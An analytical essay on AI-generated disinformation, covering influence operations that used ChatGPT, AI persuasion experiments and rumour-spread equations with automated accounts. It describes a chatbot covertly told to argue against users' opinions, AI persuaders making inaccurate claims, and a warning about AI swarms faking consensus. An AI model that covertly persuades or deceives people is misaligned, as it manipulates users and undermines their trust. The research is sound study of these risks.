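The method finds only AI-generated posts that somebody recognised as such. About 87% of the posts it identified as AI-generated contained an image, video or animation, compared with 70% of the others. If a chatbot wrote a false post that read like any other, contributors would probably have corrected the claim without mentioning AI, which would have put the post in the comparison group. The 7.3% figure is therefore the share of corrected posts that were obvious AI fakes, and it gives almost no information about how many falsehoods AI wrote. The timing of the notes may also have affected the results, because a note reduces reposts and contributors may spot a fake picture sooner than a false statistic.

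People who share these posts may not believe them. Gemma 3, which had been told that all the posts were misleading, rated 77% of the AI-generated ones as having low believability, against 62% of the others. The AI-generated posts were more often about entertainment (19% against 10%) and less often about health (4% against 11%). Somebody who reposts a fake picture of a film star because it is funny counts as a spreader in the rumour models, but doesn't believe the picture is real. Among the misleading posts in general, the less believable ones got more views and likes.

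*Speaking like Humans, Spreading like Machines* (2025), a Chinese study, used a less certain method to identify AI-written text. It compared automated accounts that posted such text with an older kind, using three years of data from Weibo, a platform similar to X. The study detected automated accounts from their profiles and behaviour, then used a trained classifier to separate AI-written posts from human ones. Accounts that posted AI-written content kept discussion closer to the topic, made its emotional tone more uniform and deepened its spread. The older kind did little to steer discussion.

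The study measured spread through comments. Its measure of speed, for example, is the number of comments per unit of time. Comments show how much people discussed a post, but not how many passed it on or changed their minds. The classifier would probably also miss the AI-written posts that sound most human, and those may be the most effective.

### Who carries the message

Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said that AI helped covert campaigns write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Two campaigns that OpenAI shut down in October 2026 got further than most by getting other people to distribute their material. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines.

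Dark Clark was a Russian operation in Latin America, aimed mainly at damaging Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators appear to have controlled a research centre through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they also used it for forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

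In what they called their biggest success, the operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru in May 2026 and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR found a Peruvian report of one such event (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. OpenAI warned that the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

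Bogus Bylines was an Iranian operation, possibly a commercial one working for a client. It invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles on the US–Iran conflict and to write emails pitching the articles to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments.

An earlier Russian campaign used a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026). Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site.

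OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and describes how far a message spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Activity | What AI did | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Internal reports, some forged documents and scripts | Press stories in two countries, a politician's response, official denials | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Polished articles and pitches to editors | Almost 100 articles, including some in an outlet with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
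| International Burke Institute | Social media posts, logos | Few views for a typical post, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |

The ratings are highest where journalists and politicians spread the message, and lowest where the operators relied on comments from their own accounts. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI saw the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* similarly reports that the impact of Rybar, a Russian network, depended more on the reach and coordination of its accounts than on AI-generated content alone.

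In the models, a news outlet is a hub, so placing an article in one gives a falsehood more connections without making it more contagious. AI helped place the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that they read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. Raising λF would be a poor way to model this effect, because AI improved the falsehood's access to hubs.

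These cases don't show how many people believed the disinformation. An outlet's 2 million followers don't all read its stories, and a story that reaches one politician gets a high rating on the Breakout Scale.

The operations OpenAI reports are a biased sample, because OpenAI can investigate only people who use its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Chinese operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which ran AI models on its own computers. OpenAI learned of its scale from a ChatGPT user who wrote about it. More careful operators would not appear in such reports. The size of the staff suggests that the operation's software could not run thousands of convincing accounts alone.

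### More output

The clearest evidence on the volume of AI-generated disinformation comes from a single website. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published more disinformation, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted generative AI. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. These findings don't show how many people the site reached.

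In model terms, the site's λF stayed about the same while the number of falsehoods rose. Publishing more falsehoods can help a campaign even if each one is no more contagious. By the standard branching-process calculation, a barely contagious falsehood, with a reproduction number of 1.05, has about a 5% chance of taking off from a single spreader. If a campaign publishes 50 such falsehoods and they spread independently, the chance that at least one takes off is 91%.

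If the reproduction number is below 1, no post spreads widely, and each additional post only adds another small audience. This seems to be the usual result for low-quality content. *Cheap Tricks*, a review of AI-enabled operations by the network-analysis company Graphika, describes campaigns that rely mainly on mass-produced, provocative, low-quality posts and get minimal engagement.

Varied wording may affect corrections more than it affects readers. The software that Arora and colleagues used to match existing notes to new posts already made many mistakes, and a campaign that rewrites the same claim for every account would make matching harder. The operations above provide no measure of how much harder.

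### Arguing with a machine

Persuasiveness is the best-measured of the four changes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy with a human or an AI persuader, and rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, the discussions typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

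The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for coaching in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
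| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI at human speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI without limits | About 13 points |

The AI was more persuasive than the human debaters because it gave people more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and one limited to a human pace made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

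Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. In experiments, the success of debunking chatbots depended largely on facts. This seemed to favour the truthful side, but a system that is free to invent facts can always supply more of them.

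Of the participants who initially disagreed with the position being argued, 48% ended up supporting it when the AI was the persuader, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead over humans was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, but it was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If the AI's effect shrank by the same proportion each month over the median follow-up of ten months, it halved about every three and a half months, though it may well have faded faster at first.

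The experiments measured policy opinions, not belief in falsehoods, and did not measure whether persuaded people went on to persuade others. The fourth experiment did measure one kind of action, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. But it is easier to get someone to donate to a well-known children's charity than to publicly repeat a disputed claim.

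If λ were proportional to the shift in opinion, it would be nearly three times as high for a conversation with an unrestricted AI as for one with an ordinary person. But the higher rate would apply only to conversations with the AI. People it persuades will go on to argue with their friends with only human speed and skill. A model that gives every spreader the AI's rate would therefore exaggerate the spread after the first step. A realistic model would also need a good estimate of how often people talk to a persuasive AI.

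### One point in eight weeks

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these two groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

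The hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. When Velez and colleagues recast one question as a yes-or-no vote, the effect was 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

Velez and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it do so. The researchers had tried to create opportunities by choosing a subject that could come up in many conversations, paying people to have at least ten conversations a week and, after five weeks, adding features that encouraged talk about the economy.

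Rarity explains the smaller part of the gap, though. Being assigned to the group raised the chance of receiving the argument by 51 percentage points. Among people who received it because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Missed delivery therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the delivered message reduced it about fivefold more. The hidden arguments totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People with more openings received more than twice as many of these short arguments but were no more persuaded.

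Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the effect of being in the group was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. This comparison is only suggestive, because the subgroup is defined by what people chose to talk about.

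Although the persuasion was restrained, people in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Arguing harder or more often would presumably have put them off more.

In a competing-rumour model, a chatbot's transmission rate is how often it presents an argument to someone multiplied by how often that argument persuades them. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion under favourable conditions. Multiplying their result by the number of people who use chatbots would greatly overstate the effect, because few people choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with one. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

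### The swarm warning

Neither experiment involved a crowd. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that coordinate covertly, join online communities, operate around the clock and continually test which messages work. Their main fear is fabricated consensus, in which many accounts make a fringe opinion look popular.

Such a swarm could influence people without winning any arguments. In the models of Tambuscio and colleagues and of Krishna and colleagues, a count of neighbours sways undecided people, and the swarm would add fake neighbours to that count. It could also silence people who come to feel outnumbered.

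The best evidence for the warning is that most of what it describes already exists. AI argues better than trained people, operators run thousands of fake accounts, and the Weibo study suggests that AI-written posts hold a discussion together better than older automated ones. An AI posing as a person loses some of its advantage because it has to write at a human pace. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI held to that pace was still about as persuasive as a coached debater and about twice as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public. They also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

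The argument that the alarm is overstated depends on AI-generated disinformation reaching few people, and the record so far supports it. The campaign comments that most resembled a swarm got the lowest rating in the table above. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms can demand proof of identity, that attention is limited, and that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion must appear in a chatbot's output, so outside auditors could catch it. That argument is weaker for a swarm, because each account may post nothing unusual.

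The sceptics are probably right about campaigns so far, but their evidence doesn't settle what a patient operator could do. The International Burke Institute's posts got few views, yet its operators' Telegram channels built audiences of 10,000 to 20,000 each, the kind of distribution Nimmo said such campaigns lacked.

An automated account in a political forum will find more openings than a household chatbot does, because the subject has already come up there, but it will seldom get a long, attentive conversation with one person. Neither the 1 point nor the 21 points from Velez and colleagues is therefore the right figure for such accounts. A model of automated falsehood should try a wide range of transmission rates for contact with an automated account, and keep them separate from the rate at which people pass the message to each other.

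## Does the effect of network degree survive when automated accounts produce the falsehood?

The effect mostly disappears, at least in the long run. If people eventually forget both messages while automated accounts keep posting the falsehood, and those accounts are as well connected as people are, average degree has no effect on the falsehood's final share. That share then depends on how contagious the falsehood is compared with the correction, and on how many people the accounts reach compared with an ordinary user.

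### What automation breaks

In the earlier models, a falsehood dies out if each spreader creates less than one new spreader before stopping. A permanent spreader never stops posting the falsehood, whether or not anybody repeats it.

A reproduction number below 1 therefore no longer means that a falsehood will die out. A falsehood with a reproduction number of 0.9 disappears if only people spread it. If automated accounts equal to 1% of the population keep posting it, and each has as many connections as a person, about 6% of people hold it at any time. Even at a reproduction number of 0.5, about 1% do. These figures come from the equations below with the correction left out.

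As long as automated accounts remain on the network and connected to people, a correction can contain the falsehood only by reducing its share.

### The falsehood's share, step by step

The calculation in this part and the next two is new and unpublished. It starts from the earlier equations for competitive exclusion, where people hold one message at a time and never switch directly from one to the other. Here people forget both messages at the same rate δ. As before, f and c are the shares of people holding the falsehood and the correction, and i = 1 − f − c is the share holding neither.

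Now add automated accounts numbering a fraction b of the human population, each reaching k_b people. An average person has b·k_b connections to them, so

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \lambda_F\, i\,(k f + k_b b) - \delta f$$

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \lambda_C k\, i c - \delta c$$

While the correction survives, it holds steady only if each of its spreaders creates exactly one new spreader before forgetting. That requires λC·k·i = δ, so

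$$i = \frac{\delta}{\lambda_C k} = \frac{1}{R_C}$$

The correction thus fixes the share of people who are open to either message. Putting this value into the first equation, setting df/dt to zero and writing r = λF/λC gives

$$f = r\left(f + \frac{k_b}{k}\,b\right)$$

and therefore

$$f = \frac{k_b}{k}\times b\times\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The last factor, r/(1 − r), is the number of people an automated account keeps believing the falsehood if it has as many connections as a person. Such an account counts as one spreader who never forgets. In the time a person takes to forget, it convinces r people, who convince r² more, and so on, and the sum r + r² + r³ + … is r/(1 − r). The factor is 4 at r = 0.8 and 19 at r = 0.95.

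If automated accounts equal 1% of the population and are as well connected as people, the falsehood therefore settles at 4% when it is 80% as contagious as the correction (r = 0.8) and at 19% when it is 95% as contagious (r = 0.95). If the correction's reproduction number is 2, the falsehood would have settled at 39% and 48% without it, so the correction greatly reduces the falsehood's share in both cases. But the small increase in the falsehood's relative contagiousness makes its remaining share almost five times as large.

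At r = 1 or more, the correction dies out. The equation for f then has no solution, because the falsehood gains people faster than it loses them as long as the correction leaves 1/R_C of the population open. The correction can also die out when r is below 1, if the accounts reach enough people. If the correction has a reproduction number of 2, it and the falsehood can together hold only half of the population. The falsehood holds all of that half, and the correction dies out, once the accounts' reach, b·k_b/k, passes 2.6% at r = 0.95 or 12.5% at r = 0.8.

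None of the studies described earlier measures r directly. If a correction spread no better than the true stories in the Twitter data of Vosoughi and colleagues, r would be about 1.7 and the correction would lose even without automated accounts.

The shares can also take a long time to reach their final values. Call the average time a person holds a message the forgetting time. With R_C = 2, the gap between the falsehood's current share and its final one halves about every four forgetting times at r = 0.8 and every 23 at r = 0.95. If the forgetting time is a week, 23 of them is more than five months. Even after all the automated accounts are removed, the ratio of people holding the falsehood to people holding the correction halves only about every 14 forgetting times at r = 0.95.

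### What happens to the average degree

The formula contains k only in the ratio k_b/k. If automated accounts gain connections as fast as people do, the ratio stays at 1 and the falsehood settles at 4% (for r = 0.8) whether people have 10 connections or 1,000.

If the accounts' reach stays fixed while people become better connected, the falsehood's share falls. Suppose each account reaches 100 people. The falsehood's share is then 8% when people have 50 connections on average, 4% when they have 100 and 2% when they have 200. The accounts post as much as before, but their posts make up a smaller part of what people hear.

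Extra connections also help the correction when it is barely surviving. If its reproduction number is 1.1, the two messages together can reach only 9% of the population, and at r = 0.8 the falsehood reaches 4% and the correction 5%. Doubling everyone's connections, including those of the automated accounts, leaves the falsehood at 4% and raises the correction to 51%, so the relative prevalence drops from about 0.8 to 0.08.

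Wang, Qing and colleagues found that a higher average degree strengthens the falsehood, but that doesn't hold in this long-run case. In the short run, a late correction is still at a disadvantage in a dense network, and automated accounts add to that disadvantage by giving the falsehood more spreaders on the first day.

### Correcting accounts that never stop

Software can also post corrections forever. The same algebra applies with the two messages swapped, so a correction that would otherwise die out survives as long as these accounts keep running. If the falsehood is 25% more contagious than the correction, correcting accounts equal to 1% of the population and as well connected as people keep the correction at 4% of the population.

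When both sides run permanent accounts, the equations have to be solved numerically. The table shows the long-run share of people who hold the falsehood. Each side's accounts equal 1% of the population and are as well connected as people, and R_C is 2.

| r, how contagious the falsehood is compared with the correction | No automated accounts | Accounts posting the falsehood only | Accounts on both sides |
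|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 4% | 3.6% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 19% | 13% |
| 1 | Depends on the starting shares | 51% | 26% |
| 1.25 | 60% | 61% | 57% |

Correcting accounts change the outcome most when the two messages are about equally contagious. They add little when the correction is clearly more contagious, and they are overwhelmed when the falsehood is. At r = 1, the ratio of the two shares equals the ratio of the two groups' reach, so matching the other side's accounts produces an even split.

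### What the calculation leaves out

An automated account may be more or less convincing than a friend. If contact with one transmits the falsehood at rate λ_b, the result is multiplied by λ_b/λF. At r = 0.8, accounts a tenth as persuasive as people keep the falsehood at 0.4%, and accounts three times as persuasive keep it at 12%. The evidence on persuasion described earlier is compatible with both possibilities.

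The model also assumes that the falsehood's share rises in proportion to the number of accounts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this for large campaigns. In the retweet chains it examined, links between coordinated accounts and other users levelled off at about half of all links as more coordinated accounts took part. Beyond some point, then, each extra account adds less contact with ordinary users, so a count of accounts overstates their reach.

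*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) uses a simulation to study how accounts win followers. Each simulated user has a feed of limited length and either posts something new or reposts an item from the feed, choosing more appealing items more often. The appeal of a person's post matches its quality, while automated accounts post worthless items that may look attractive. The main setting is infiltration, the probability that a person follows any given automated account.

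In the simulation, the average quality of what people shared fell abruptly once each person followed, on average, about 1% of the automated accounts. In a network of 10,000 people, that gives each account about 100 human followers. Above that level, making the worthless posts more attractive did little further harm because they already filled the feeds. In the minimal model, the accounts' reach and persuasiveness count equally, and the falsehood's share grows smoothly with either until the correction dies out. The models probably differ because feeds in the simulation have limited room, so each worthless post pushes out another post, and reposts do the same in other people's feeds.

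Lou and colleagues also let the accounts target people with many followers. At low infiltration, this was slightly more harmful than attracting followers at random. Above 1% infiltration it was less harmful, because the worthless posts were concentrated in the feeds of a few hubs and did not reach many ordinary users. This qualifies the earlier result that hubs make a falsehood almost impossible to stop. Hubs matter less when the accounts already reach most of the population directly than when the falsehood depends on people to spread it.

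The simulation reproduced two patterns seen on Twitter and Facebook, one of which is that human sharing of unreliable articles tends to grow faster than sharing by automated accounts. This is weak support for the simulation, because people and automated accounts may both share articles that would spread anyway. *If It Looks Like a User* (2026), a review of such simulations, says that researchers rarely validate them against the results of real interventions.

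### Do other people make up for the partisans?

Merlino and colleagues reach a more reassuring result when they add partisans, who never verify anything and always repeat the opinion they were inclined towards, to their model of costly verification. They conclude that partisans do not change how common the truth and the rumour are. They argue that other people expect to hear the rumour more often and so verify more, by exactly enough to cancel the partisans' effect.

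The argument contradicts itself. In this model, people decide how much to check based on how common each opinion is. If the partisans left both opinions as common as before, nobody would have a reason to check more. But fewer people would be checking, each as much as before, so the rumour would become more common. The proof shows only that partisans have the same effect as a general fall in the success rate of verification, not that others check enough to make up for it.

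In some cases, partisans lead other people to check less. The earlier table for this model included a case where the verification cost is 0.15, people succeed in checking 63% of unwelcome messages, and 2.3 people hold the truth for each person holding the rumour. If a tenth of the population are partisans, solving the same equations gives a success rate of 54% among everyone else and a ratio of 1.8. The ratio would have been 2.0 if the others had kept checking as before. They check less because an unwelcome message is now more likely to have come from a partisan, so it is weaker evidence that they are wrong. When the verification cost is low enough for people to check welcome messages too, partisans make those messages more suspect, and the extra checking may offset part of the damage.

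Partisans also differ from automated accounts in having to hear about a subject before they talk about it. If λk is below 1, both messages therefore die out in this model, even among partisans. Accounts that inject the rumour would remove that threshold here too, but they could not drive out the truth, because the half of the population inclined towards it answers the rumour on hearing it. Even if every message came from an automated account, the rumour could at most match the truth. In the minimal model, by contrast, people answer a falsehood only if they have already heard the correction, so the correction can disappear.

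Merlino and colleagues leave out malicious actors who keep creating new opposing messages and suggest them as a subject for future work.

### Language models playing the users

*Dynamic Simulation Framework for Disinformation Dissemination and Correction With Social Bots* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts malicious and correcting automated accounts into one simulation, called MADD. It has six communities, including politics and sports, each with about 100 users modelled on real X accounts. The language model DeepSeek-V3 helps determine how each user reacts to a post. Malicious accounts make up 15% of each community and correcting accounts 5%.

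The correcting accounts used either facts, such as verified data, or stories, such as someone's personal experience. They began early, midway or late in the spread, and Qiao and colleagues compared each run with one that had no organised correction. In the business, politics and technology communities, early corrections that used facts reduced the number of people spreading the falsehood much more than those that used stories. The two worked about equally well in education and sports, and neither made much difference in entertainment. Corrections that began midway or late did little in most communities, and in politics they sometimes made things worse.

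The result on timing agrees with the evidence from Community Notes, probably for a similar reason. In most of the simulated communities, the share of users spreading the falsehood peaked about a third of the way through the run. Users also became better at recognising the falsehood, on average, even without organised correction, so a late correction had less left to correct. The finding that corrections did harm in politics deserves little weight, because experiments on real people have rarely found that corrections backfire. Qiao and colleagues attribute the harm to echo chambers.

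The simulation can't show how much automation matters either, because Qiao and colleagues never varied the shares of malicious accounts (15%) and correcting accounts (5%), as they acknowledge. Those shares could matter a great deal. In the minimal model with R_C = 2 and r = 0.8, malicious accounts equal to 15% of the population drive the correction out and leave 52% of people holding the falsehood. Adding correcting accounts equal to 5% brings the correction back and lowers the falsehood to 31%. With malicious accounts at 1%, only 4% of people hold the falsehood without correcting accounts, so adding the same 5% could lower it by at most 4 percentage points.

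### AI systems that learn from what they distort

The automated accounts discussed so far repeat one falsehood without changing it. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models an AI system whose errors depend on what people believe, because its developers retrain it on what people write. The paper's model tracks only distortion, the average distance between people's beliefs and the truth, and does not include corrections or separate messages. People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from each other. In each round, verification and forgetting remove a share d of the distortion, and talk between people multiplies what they pass on by an amplification index, written G here. G combines the effects of denser connections, more engagement and ranking algorithms.

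Suppose that the AI's error stays constant at q. Beliefs then settle at a distortion of

$$\frac{(1-d)\,\mu\, q}{1-G(1-d)(1-\mu)}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. This corresponds to the permanent spreaders of the minimal model, and the distortion likewise never reaches zero. If AI provides a fifth of people's information and a fifth of the distortion disappears each round, people end up with 0.44 times the AI's error when G is 1, and 1.5 times when G is 1.4. Above about 1.56 the distortion grows without limit.

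Degree cancelled in the minimal model, but amplification matters here because no rival message also benefits from it. Amplification is not quite the same as degree, because each person in Bos and Bosi's model divides a fixed amount of attention among sources, so an extra connection takes attention from the others. Denser connections raise the distortion only because the model assumes that they raise G.

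When the AI is retrained, its next error is a weighted average of its current error and the distortion in society. People's beliefs and the AI then either both return to the truth or both drift away from it for ever. Bos and Bosi conclude that if conversation between people would be stable without AI, then the more people rely on AI, the more of its errors a regulator has to filter out to prevent the drift.

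Their formula implies otherwise. Without any filtering, the system is stable if

$$(1-d)\left[(1-\mu)G+\mu\right] < 1$$

If conversation is stable without AI, (1 − d)G is below 1 and the condition holds for every value of μ, so no filtering is needed in the region where the paper says the requirement rises. Filtering becomes necessary only when people would amplify errors without limit on their own. In that case the requirement falls as AI use grows, because AI output in this model replaces conversation that people would have amplified. With G = 1.4 and d = 0.2, a regulator has to filter 35% of the AI's error when people get 20% of their information from AI, 10% when they get 30%, and nothing when they get 40%.

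The retraining case also describes disinformation poorly. The AI in that case has no source of error of its own, so it recovers the truth as society does. An operator who wants people to believe a falsehood won't let the system unlearn it, so disinformation corresponds to the case of constant error.

### When the feed chooses what people see

All of these models assume a stable set of connections, or at least a fixed rate of contact between people. But recommendation feeds also show people posts from accounts they don't follow. Wang and Yue (2026), in *Dynamics and optimal control of a fractional-order propagation model*, treat this as a second way for a rumour to spread, alongside personal contact. Their model includes a variable for how strongly a platform's algorithm promotes the rumour, which rises when people spread it, reinforces itself to some extent, and otherwise fades.

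The algorithm greatly increases spread but does not remove the threshold. If too few people pass the rumour on, the promotion fades and the rumour dies out. Recommendation alone therefore differs from a permanent spreader, because someone else has to start and sustain the rumour.

Wang and Yue's formula for the reproduction number leaves out how strongly human sharing influences the algorithm, so it would count recommendations even from an algorithm that ignored sharing. Counting new cases directly at their listed settings gives about 16.6, with 4.3 from personal contact and 12.3 from recommendations. Doubling everyone's connections would double only the 4.3, raising the total by about a quarter. The algorithm's rates are assumptions, but the total would still rise less than proportionally with connections on any platform where recommendations supply most of the views.

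They advise restricting the algorithm strongly at first and relying more on law and education later. This follows largely from their assumption that the cost of restricting the algorithm grows exponentially with time while the other costs stay constant.

If the algorithm can't tell automated activity from human activity, automated accounts' likes and reposts keep the rumour promoted even when no person is spreading it. The promotion therefore never fades to zero, and the threshold disappears again. This happens even if the accounts have no followers.

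The minimal model can take in such a feed. Suppose that people read a fixed number of posts a day and that a share w of them are recommendations. For every post by a person among the recommendations, automated accounts place p posts of their own. The falsehood then settles at

$$f = \left[(1-w)\,\frac{k_b}{k}\,b + w\,p\right]\times\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Because users read a fixed number of posts, following more accounts no longer gives them more contacts. Average degree still matters only in the part of the feed that comes from followed accounts, and only relative to the automated accounts' reach.

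For example, let automated accounts equal 1% of the population, with a tenth as many followers as people have, and let r be 0.8. If people see only accounts they follow, the falsehood holds 0.4% of the population. Now suppose that by promoting each other's posts, the accounts get 3 into the recommendations for every 100 by people. The falsehood's share rises to 6% if half of the feed is recommended and to 11% if nine-tenths is. If the platform instead keeps such posts out of its recommendations (p = 0) and half of the feed is recommended, the share is 0.2%, half of what it is without recommendations.

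Follower counts are a poor guide to p. A more useful measure is the ratio of the views an automated account's posts get, from followers and strangers together, to the views an ordinary user's posts get when sharing the same falsehood. Platforms already record views. The low view counts for most of the campaigns described earlier suggest that this ratio has usually been small, though these are only the campaigns that investigators caught.
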